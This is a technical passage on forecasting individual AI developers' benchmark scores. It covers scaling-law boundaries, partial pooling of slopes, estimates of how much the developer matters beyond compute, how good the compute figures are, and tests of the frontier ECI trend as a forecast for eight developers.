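Another way to handle differences between model families is to predict what the best models can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. The paper fits this boundary as an S-shaped curve in log compute, using about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and more than 2,000 new ones. The models had also gone through later training stages, and often several shared a base model. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

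To test whether the boundary holds over time, the researchers divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in June, September and December 2024 and March 2025. They fitted a curve to the models from each of the first three periods and tested it on those from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Since the share can't exceed 100%, this shows only that no more than 4% of the new models beat a boundary that 2% should have beaten.

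The error in this share, measured separately at different levels of compute and averaged over all six benchmarks, was 2.2 percentage points. A flat boundary that ignored compute had an error of 3.6 points. Accounting for compute reduced the error, but a forecaster who ignored it would not have done terribly by this measure when predicting three months ahead.

The main exception was mathematics, where newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. In a related fit that uses model size and date, the attainable MATH score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while its attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who knew a developer's compute exactly could therefore still have been wrong about its mathematics score by most of the scale. Zhang and colleagues later checked about 2,400 more open models, released between April 2024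 and March 2026. The old boundaries still mostly held, with mathematics again the main exception.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their fit on principal components. Ruan and colleagues had found roughly straight lines within model families even for the second and third components, but in the pooled data only the first clearly rises with compute. A developer's compute budget therefore helps predict the general capability of its models, but not whether they will be relatively stronger at code or at something else.

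For a single developer, the boundary is an upper limit. It doesn't indicate how far below that limit the developer's models will fall, and models with similar compute differ widely in performance. It would be a better forecast for a developer whose models had repeatedly come close to it.

### Tasks with no dependable curve

Scores on individual tasks often do not follow the regular upward curve that the forecasts so far assume. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that other researchers had used to relate scores to pretraining loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

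The choice of test text mattered too. Losses are comparable only if all models predict the same text, so researchers have to choose one. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the models trained on RedPajama looked better when loss was measured on C4, and those trained on C4 looked better when it was measured on computer code. Comparing two developers by their pretraining losses requires the same kind of choice.

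Results also differed between research groups. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one group's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another's, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one group's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. A single developer's few public models could also cover too narrow a range to show a trend.

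These findings weaken forecasts that use a developer's loss to predict its score on a particular test. They don't refute the observational law, which predicts task performance from other benchmark scores and not from loss. A composite index also averages out many of the irregularities.

The same three researchers and others then tested how well such laws transfer. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-shaped curves from loss to score on one set of training runs and applied them to others. Even with the true later losses, which a real forecaster would not have, the errors on unfamiliar model families were about four times as large as on repeat runs of familiar models.

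Their alternative is a small neural network that learns from 144 past training runs how scores tend to develop. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicts the rest. Across 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves, even though the curves were given perfect inputs. One simpler version, which uses the new run's early scores but no losses, still beat the curves on nine of the ten groups of tasks that the paper lists.

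### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a standard statistical method for combining one member's short record with data from the rest of its group. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) describes it alongside two alternatives. Complete pooling gives every member the same parameter, and no pooling estimates each member's parameter from its own data alone. Partial pooling lets the parameters differ but treats them as draws from a common distribution, whose mean and spread the data help to estimate.

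For slopes this leads to a simple formula. Let g be the average slope across developers and τ the standard deviation of their true slopes around it. Let b be the slope fitted to one developer's own models, and σ its standard error. The partially pooled estimate is

w × b + (1 − w) × g

The weight w should make the expected error as small as possible. The own slope misses the truth by σ and the group's by τ, and the two errors are independent, so the expected squared error is

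w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wσ² = (1 − w)τ², and therefore

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A developer's own slope gets more weight if developers truly differ a lot, and less if its own data are noisy.

Suppose the average slope is 14 ECI points a year, developers' true slopes vary around it with a standard deviation of 3, and scores typically fall three points above or below a developer's line. Two developers both have a fitted slope of 23 points a year, but one has three evenly spaced releases over one year and the other has ten over three years.

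| | Few models | Many models |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope, b | 23 | 23 |
| Standard error, σ | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Weight on own slope, w | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Partially pooled slope | 17.0 | 22.1 |
| Typical error of that slope | 2.4 | 0.9 |

With the same fitted slope, the forecast gain over two years is about 34 points for the first developer and about 44 for the second. Pooling clearly improves the forecast for the first developer, whose own slope would typically be off by 4.2 points a year, compared with 3 for the group's slope. It barely improves the forecast for the second developer.

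τ is hard to estimate because there are only a handful of leading developers, and much of the visible spread in their slopes is noise. The first developer's slope would be 14.5 if τ were 1 instead of 3, and 20 if it were 6. Hardy and colleagues' percentages can't be used to estimate τ, because they describe the return on model size among leaderboard uploads, not points gained per year.

The average g should be the mean of the developers' own slopes, which may differ from the slope of the frontier trend. The formula also assumes that each developer's slope stays constant. If a developer's trend changes after a long record, the formula still gives a high weight to its old slope.

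### One model and a borrowed law

A developer's slope can't be estimated from a single model. For a developer with only one, σ is effectively infinite, w is zero, and the forecast uses the group's slope. The developer's one model still sets the level of the forecast.

Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested how well this works for pretraining loss. They collected results for 485 models in more than 40 families and used a law of the form

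L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters are constants. When they fitted families separately, all five constants often differed dramatically. They then took A and a, which describe the effect of model size, from earlier research on other models. The remaining constants came from checkpoints (copies saved during training) of models in the new family, in some cases a single one.

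In OLMo, a family of open models, checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model predicted the loss of a seven-billion-parameter model to within 1%. Choshen and colleagues consider an error of about 4% the best that forecasters can usually expect, since retraining the same model can change its loss by up to 3.5%.

The method worked badly for OPT, Meta's 2022 model family. Its predictions for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when the researchers started from models with 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. Assuming that the largest model would be no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of about 18% across families, which is lower than two of the three OPT errors.

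Extrapolation distance explains part of this, since the errors shrink when the starting model is larger. But going from 30 to 175 billion parameters, a factor of about six, produced an error at least 15 times as large as the OLMo test, which covered a factor of seven. The borrowed slope suited one family but not the other, and a forecaster with only one model from each could not have known which one it would suit.

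## How much the developer matters once compute is known

Borrowing a slope works for some model families and fails for others, but the differences between developers might still be small compared with the differences in training compute. If so, a forecaster with a good compute figure could mostly ignore who trained the model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. By "secret sauce" they mean whatever lets one developer get more out of the same compute than another.

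### From a developer effect to a compute factor

Most of the models come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the researchers added closed and very large models from other sources. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, corrected for random guessing, and fitted

logit(score_i) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Here C_i is the training compute of model i, δ_t is the effect of its release period, and ν_j is the effect of its developer relative to a group of small developers. The remainder, ε_i, is the model's own effect. The fitted β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

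An effect e raises the score as much as multiplying compute by M would if β log₁₀(M) = e. That gives

M = 10^(e / 0.789)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 converts to a compute factor of 10^0.357, or 2.3. Microsoft's 1.407 converts to about 61 (the published 60.5 comes from unrounded coefficients). By the same formula, the last period's effect of 0.692 means that models from late 2024 and early 2025 needed 7.5 times less compute for a given score than those from the first year. The middle period's effect was already slightly higher, at 0.702, so all of this shared progress came between the first period and the second.

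Mertens and colleagues then divided the variance in scores using a Shapley decomposition, which averages each variable's contribution over every order in which the variables could enter the regression.

| Sample | Compute | Shared progress | Developer | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 32% | 3% | 18% | 47% |
| 122 models from ten major developers | 45% | 5% | 14% | 36% |

When the 122 models were split at the median compute, the developer's share of the variance reached 34% in one half. The unexplained share was 39% among the larger models and 32% among the smaller ones. These shares depend on how much each variable varies in the sample. In the full data, models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th, so compute can explain a large share of the variance.

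### The frontier and the spread within developers

The headline result is that compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The share is 77% for the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for the best model of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These percentages depend on the baseline chosen for compute, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero. The coefficients reproduce them with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, far below the compute used for any serious model. A baseline of 10^22 FLOP would give roughly 52% and 81%.

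The change from one model to the other doesn't have this problem. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3. The models' own effects subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards and Llama 2 70B was efficient by Meta's. On these figures, the nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute was enough to produce the entire gain.

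Efficiency mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to this drop.

The differences between models from the same developer were large too. After accounting for compute and period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. Two models with the same developer, period and compute could score 35% and 65%. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that pace, a 41-fold increase takes 2.3 years, or between 2.1 and 2.7 years given Epoch AI's 90% interval of four- to sixfold annual growth.

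Some of this spread comes from specialisation, because a model tuned for code won't necessarily do well on MMLU-Pro. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the gap is 186-fold, or more than three years of compute growth, perhaps because only some developers deliberately worked on mathematics.

These results still support a good case for aggregate laws. Microsoft and Nvidia have the extreme developer effects, but their models in the data are mostly small. Converted to compute factors, the effects for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are about 6, 9, 10 and 13. The best is only about twice the worst, a gap equal to less than six months of compute growth, while frontier compute grew by a factor of thousands. If this argument is right, anyone who knows how much compute a leading developer will use knows most of what matters about its next flagship model. Mertens and colleagues similarly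 conclude that a developer without superior access to compute is unlikely to stay ahead for long.

### Few models at the top, and a different slope

The regression's estimates are least precise for the developers at the centre of that argument. The estimated effect is 0.805 for OpenAI (standard error 0.692), 0.740 for Anthropic (0.663) and 0.890 for xAI (0.745). Taking the slope as given, the 95% interval for Anthropic's compute factor runs from a fifth to nearly 400. The researchers normally gave a developer its own effect only if it had more than three models, but they included these three developers because their models are well known and perform well.

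Much of this uncertainty is probably common to all three. Comparing them with small developers means extending the regression's slope over several orders of magnitude of compute, so an error in the slope shifts all three effects together. The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be known more precisely than either developer's effect alone.

But among major developers' models, the slope is steeper for smaller models than for larger ones. A tenfold increase in compute adds 1.10 to the log-odds for the smaller models (standard error 0.24) and 0.47 for the larger ones (standard error 0.12). A model at 50% would rise to 75% in the first case and 61% in the second. A forecaster who used the overall slope of 0.789 for a frontier model would overestimate the gain from extra compute.

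The slope also affects how different developers look, because it is the divisor in the conversion to compute factors. The published coefficients give these efficiencies relative to Meta:

| Developer | All 809 models | Larger models of major developers |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2.8 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 2.2 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 1.8 | 18 |
| Google | 1.3 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.5 | 7 |

DeepSeek goes from half as efficient as Meta in the first column to seven times as efficient in the second. The second column is based on 61 models, so its values should not be taken literally. But it covers the kind of model that frontier forecasts are about, and for those models the developer seems to matter a great deal. The small differences in the first column were the main support for the aggregate view.

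Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.64 in the first period and about 0.80 in the last, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their results were similar when they used two other S-shaped curves, replaced the three periods with quarterly effects or a smooth time trend, or used a different list of main developers. These checks make it less likely that developer effects merely reflect release dates. None of them allowed the slope to differ between developers, or between large and small models.

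### How good the compute figures are

OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in their regression. Epoch AI has listed a figure about 60 times lower, 6.4 × 10²⁵, which it marks as imprecise. A separate Epoch AI analysis of OpenAI's spending assumes that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the top of this range is about a seventh of the figure in the regression. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

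Using a compute estimate from the middle of the hardware range, compute's contribution to the gain over Llama 2 70B would fall from 2.9 to about 2.0, out of a total gain of 2.5. With the slope for larger models, it would be 1.2. Neither number is a proper correction, because overstated compute at the high end also makes the fitted slope too flat, and a refit with better data would steepen it. Compute could still be the largest single contributor, but the claim that it explains the whole gain depends on a compute estimate that is probably much too high.

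The figures for 16 models, including large closed ones, come from LifeArchitect.ai, a site run by Alan D. Thompson, who is not the Thompson who co-wrote the study. Alan D. Thompson (2026) says that an estimate of two trillion parameters means roughly one to three trillion. Some of his estimates have proved accurate. For example, he put Grok-3 at three trillion parameters in February 2025, and xAI's chief executive confirmed that number in November. But training compute also depends on the number of tokens, which he also has to estimate.

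His method creates another problem for the regression, because one of his inputs is how much a model improves on benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. If a high MMLU-Pro score raises the compute estimate, compute will appear to explain the score. Epoch AI also infers compute from benchmark results for several closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but compute inferred from scores isn't independent evidence of how efficiently a developer turns compute into scores.

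Mertens and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. Compute remained the largest contributor at the frontier, where the best model of the last period was now DeepSeek V3, with 73.2%. The scores imply a gain of 1.8 in log-odds over Llama 2 70B, of which compute contributed 1.5. (The published components add up to only 1.2, so the exact split is doubtful.)

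This check also has a problem with its compute estimate. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (about 37 billion out of 685 billion). Thompson's *Models Table* lists total parameters for such models, and the rerun's 10^25.8 FLOP matches the six-times rule applied to all 685 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using only the active parameters gives 10^24.5 FLOP, about 18 times less. With that figure and the study's slope, compute would have contributed only about 0.5 of the 1.8 gain. Most of the gain would have come from better methods, whether shared or DeepSeek's own.

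Minitron 4B shows an error in the other direction. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on 94 billion tokens. The 10^21.4 FLOP attributed to Minitron 4B is about what the retraining took. Training the parent model on eight trillion tokens had already taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Google used for Flan UL2. A developer that already has a suitable large model does get the 50-fold saving, but one starting from scratch would not. Microsoft's Phi models benefit in a similar way from their synthetic training text.

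### Reasoning models and changing developers

Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Including them hardly changed the variance shares. It lowered the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, but compute remained the largest driver.

That exclusion matters more for forecasts made now. The ECI frontier's gain of 14 points a year depends on reasoning models. Models without reasoning training have gained only 6 a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that the new training methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In the regression, a tenfold saving is worth 0.79 in log-odds, slightly more than all the shared progress in the study. GPT-5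 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better on many tasks. A forecaster who knew only GPT-5's compute and the study's slope would have predicted that it would do worse than GPT-4.5.

The equation is also limited because it gives each developer one effect for the whole two and a half years and the same β as every other developer. Suppose a developer's efficiency relative to the others triples each year, rising from 1 to 9 over two years. The regression would give it a single factor of around 3. Its earliest models would be about a third as efficient as that factor implies and its latest about three times as efficient, and the regression would count this difference as variation between models. A forecast from the fixed effect would understate the next model's efficiency by at least a factor of three.

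Mertens and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they had too few observations to let developer effects change over time, so any changes end up in the model effects. Part of the 41-fold spread could therefore come from developers pulling away from the group or falling behind it. The results are compatible with either stable or growing differences between developers. Partial pooling could help distinguish the two, but it would need several comparable models per developer, with reliable compute figures and dates.

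### What outsiders know about compute in 2026

Estimates of developers' total computing capacity have improved since the study. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents. They cover capacity used for research, training and inference (running models for users).

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
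|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is well supported. The company has disclosed capacity of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), converting the 2025 capacity into chips gives 1.74 million, and a separate calculation from reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million.

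The estimate of Anthropic's compute rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, in which it put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips and growth late in the year might explain the gap. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main difficulty is estimating how much of the parent company's hardware goes to frontier AI.

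The highest median is 2.8 times the lowest, a small difference compared with the 41-fold spread in efficiency. If one of two otherwise equally good developers trained a model with 2.8 times as much compute, the other's model would still perform better about three times in ten. This estimate uses the study's slope and its spread between models, and assumes the spread follows a bell curve. Compute predicts the whole field's progress over five years well, but it is much worse at predicting which developer is ahead at a given time.

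A developer's total compute is also a poor guide to the size of a particular training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024. Depending on its assumptions about chips, days and prices, it puts the cost of GPT-4.5's final training run between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Most of the rest went to experiments and other models. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, but its flagship model used less training compute than the previous one.

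Forecasting a developer's capacity is easier than forecasting what it will do with it. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 is already visible. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Spending plans also help forecast capacity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

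Developers sometimes use data centres they don't own, however. SpaceX built the largest known site, Colossus 2, and now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Growth in a developer's computing capacity may also become harder to sustain. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, while OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A developer can grow faster than the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it, and Epoch AI expects the leading developers' growth to depend more closely on total production once their share is large.

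Ten times the compute is worth about nine points on the ECI scale, so these uncertainties can be converted into points. The interval for Anthropic's total capacity is a factor of 1.4 either way, or between one and two points. The hardware range for GPT-4.5 is a factor of about two either way, or three points, even though that run has already happened. Efficiency varies between a developer's own models with a standard deviation of about a factor of four, or six points. This would be smaller for flagship models alone, since the data include small and specialised ones. But if it is even close to six points, a forecaster who knew the compute exactly could miss by as much as the simple forecast for Meta did, which used no compute figures.

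## The frontier trend as a forecast for eight developers

A time trend can be fitted without compute figures, using only scores and release dates, which are public. Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the ECI, using scores as they stood on 1 September 2026. The line for models without reasoning training rises 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises 14. No record-setting reasoning model has scored much more than two points above or below its line. A single developer's progress is harder to predict, and Epoch AI's scores are detailed enough to measure how much harder.

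### How Epoch AI fits the lines

Each line is a least-squares fit to the models that had the highest score of their kind, reasoning or non-reasoning, on release. The non-reasoning line is based on ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line is based on thirteen, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-4.5's score of 137.6 counts as a non-reasoning record, although the reasoning model o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. The non-reasoning line stops at GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI treats everything released after it as a reasoning model.

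On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.6. The trend jumped by 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old pace, and its slope more than doubled.

Epoch AI's older fit, from December 2025, dated the break to April 2024. It used two line segments that had to meet, so it did not allow a jump, and it found slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model came out. This may be because such a fit can imitate a sudden jump only by bending early and then climbing more steeply. The later pace is better established than the date of the change, because the older fit's interval for the later slope, 13 to 18 points a year, includes the newer estimate of 14.

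Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions of later scores, mainly up to six months ahead. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

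These were proper forecasting tests, but they tested forecasts for the developers as a group. Epoch AI's broad conclusions held in a version that used all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead of only the record-setters, but that version also fitted a single curve to all three developers.

### What the 90% interval covers

Epoch AI draws a 90% interval around each line. It refits the index on 500 random resamples of the data, works out the record-setters afresh each time and fits a line to them. It then allows for the scatter of record-setters around their line. The chance that the next record-setter, released on date t, scores below x is

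F(x | t) = (1/500) Σ_d F_ν((x − a_d − b_d t) / s_d)

Here a_d and b_d are the intercept and slope of the line in resample d, and s_d is the scatter around it. F_ν is Student's t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails that suits small samples. Its shape varies slightly between resamples. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined distribution. For 1 January 2027, the line reaches just under 170, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.4.

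The trend line has passed one early check. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, which was not in the data, a score of 166 on 16 September. The trend value for that week was 165.8.

But the interval forecasts the next model that sets a record, and most models don't set one. Between January and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released 18 models that beat the same developer's previous best. Only five scored inside the interval for their release dates, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The other 13 scored below it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed by about a point each, and Meta's Muse Spark by about four. Epoch AI never offered the interval as a forecast for these models. Someone who used it to forecast "the next Gemini" or "the next Grok" would have predicted too high a score nearly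 every time.

### Who set the records

OpenAI released ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models. Google DeepMind released two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic one, Claude Fable 5. A line through OpenAI's ten models alone also rises about 14 points a year. The reasoning trend is therefore close to OpenAI's own trend, and the other three models lie near it. The non-reasoning line is more evenly split, with four models from OpenAI and three each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other five developers do not appear on either line.

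The leading model changes often. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between GPT-4 and the end of June 2026, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days. The next-longest leads were 98 days for o1 and 96 for o1-mini.

The leading developer changes less often than the leading model. In the September scores, eight of the 17 changes since GPT-4 replaced one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI led for all but about 40 days of the 21 months between the releases of o1-mini and Claude Fable 5. Google DeepMind's two leads lasted 16 and 23 days.

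Some of these leads are too narrow to trust. Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change at the top, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In the table behind Epoch AI's count of leads, published in early July, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points. By September Claude Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8. The order changed because the estimates moved, since neither model had a new version. Each estimate has a 90% interval of about three points either way.

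### A forecast for each developer

The following test is a new calculation from Epoch AI's September scores, not Epoch AI's own analysis. Take each developer's best score on 31 July of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and try to predict the last from the first two. Both forecasts start from the developer's 2025 score. The first adds the amount that the frontier gained in the previous year, from 130.0 to 147.5:

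forecast = score in 2025 + 17.5

The second adds the developer's own previous gain:

forecast = score in 2025 + (score in 2025 − score in 2024)

In the last two columns of the table, a plus sign means that the forecast was too high.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Gain to 2025 | Gain to 2026 | Error with frontier's gain | Error with own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 128.8 | 147.5 | 161.7 | 18.7 | 14.2 | +3.3 | +4.5 |
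| Google DeepMind | 127.2 | 145.8 | 154.6 | 18.7 | 8.8 | +8.7 | +9.9 |
| Anthropic | 130.0 | 143.0 | 162.5 | 13.0 | 19.5 | −2.0 | −6.4 |
| Meta | 129.0 | 133.0 | 154.3 | 4.1 | 21.3 | −3.8 | −17.2 |
| DeepSeek | 124.6 | 142.0 | 154.4 | 17.4 | 12.4 | +5.1 | +5.0 |
| Alibaba | 125.3 | 144.8 | 153.6 | 19.4 | 8.8 | +8.7 | +10.7 |
| Mistral | 127.5 | 135.3 | 142.5 | 7.8 | 7.2 | +10.3 | +0.7 |
| xAI | none | 146.9 | 153.9 | none | 7.0 | +10.5 | none |
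| Frontier | 130.0 | 147.5 | 162.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 | | |

The earliest xAI model in the table is Grok-2, from December 2024, so only the first forecast is possible for xAI. For the other seven developers, forecasts based on the frontier's gain had a mean absolute error of 6.0 points, compared with 7.8 for forecasts based on the developer's own gain. The frontier's gain was closer for five of the seven. The two forecasts were practically tied for DeepSeek.

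The group trend forecasts better, but the result is fragile. Its advantage of 1.8 points across the seven developers has a standard error of about 2.6. Without Meta, the order reverses, with average errors of 6.4 points using the frontier's gain and 6.2 using the developer's own. All the developers also share a single forecast year, so anything that slowed or sped up the whole field would shift all the errors together.

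The choice of developers also affects the result. The frontier forecast would have been most accurate for Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, whose score rose from 140.6 to 157.3, within a point of the prediction.

### What the frontier forecast assumes

If everyone gains 17.5 points, nobody gets closer to the frontier or further from it. The frontier forecast therefore amounts to a prediction that every developer's gap will stay exactly as it is, and its error has two parts:

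error = (forecast frontier − actual frontier) + (new gap − old gap)

The first part was the same for all eight developers. The frontier gained 15.0 points instead of 17.5, which made every forecast 2.5 points too high. One likely reason is that the previous year's gain was measured from a non-reasoning model to a reasoning model, so it included the one-off jump of about 4.7 points as well as ordinary progress.

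The second part was usually larger. The next table gives each developer's distance from the frontier, with points converted into months at the reasoning trend's rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Points behind, July 2025 | Months behind, July 2025 | Points behind, July 2026 | Months behind, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| xAI | 0.6 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.7 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
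| Alibaba | 2.7 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Anthropic | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5.5 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| Mistral | 12.2 | 10.4 | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| Meta | 14.5 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

In July 2025, six developers were within six points of each other. A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were together at the top, five developers were clustered about eight points behind them, and Mistral was 20 points behind. Each developer's forecast error combines the change in its gap to the frontier with the frontier's own shortfall of 2.5 points against the forecast. Mistral's gap grew by 7.8 points, so its forecast was 10.3 points too high. For Anthropic and Meta, the two parts partly offset each other. Anthropic closed a gap of 4.5 points, but its forecast was only 2.0 points too low. With a perfect forecast of the frontier, the errors for Anthropic and Meta would have been larger, at 4.5 and 6.3 points.

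Knowing the frontier's gain exactly would have reduced the average error across the seven developers from 6.0 to 4.9 points. Most of the error therefore came from developers changing places, which the frontier trend does not describe.

The gaps in months are less certain than the gaps in points. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models (those anyone can download) have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months. Mistral's 142.5 is roughly what o1 scored in December 2024, so matching scores to release dates puts Mistral 19 months behind instead of 17. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for benchmarks. If so, DeepSeek's open models would be further behind than their scores suggest.

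### Why Meta and Mistral came out so differently

In July 2025 Meta's best score was 133.0 and Mistral's was 135.3. Both had gained little over the previous year, and both were well over ten points behind. Meta then gained 21 points, after moving from its Llama models to the new Muse line, while Mistral gained 7. A forecaster could not have predicted from their earlier scores which of them was about to catch up.

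Neither method could have worked for both Meta and Mistral. Meta's own record implied a score of 137.1 in 2026, which was 17 points too low, while the frontier's gain implied 150.5, which was much closer. For Mistral, the frontier's gain implied 152.8, which was far too high, because Mistral continued at almost exactly its earlier slow pace. Anthropic resembles Meta, but the effect was milder. It gained less than the frontier in the first year and then sped up from late 2025, so a forecast from its own earlier pace missed more of the improvement than the frontier's gain did.

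There is also a statistical reason to distrust a single year's gain. Suppose a developer improves at a constant b points a year, and each yearly score misses its line by an independent random error e with standard deviation s. If the group's gain is g, the two forecasts have these errors:

own gain: 2e₂₀₂₅ − e₂₀₂₄ − e₂₀₂₆

group's gain: (g − b) + e₂₀₂₅ − e₂₀₂₆

The 2025 error counts double in the first line, because an unusually low score both lowers the starting point and makes the developer look slow. The expected squared errors are 6s² for the own gain and (g − b)² + 2s² for the group's. The own gain is the better choice only if

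|g − b| > 2s

If a developer's scores typically differ from its trend line by three points, its own last gain is a more reliable forecast than the group's pace only when its true pace differs from the group's by more than six points a year. Averaged over the two years, Anthropic gained 16.2 points a year and Meta 12.7, both within six points of the 17.5 used in the forecast. Mistral gained 7.5 points a year, ten points below that rate.

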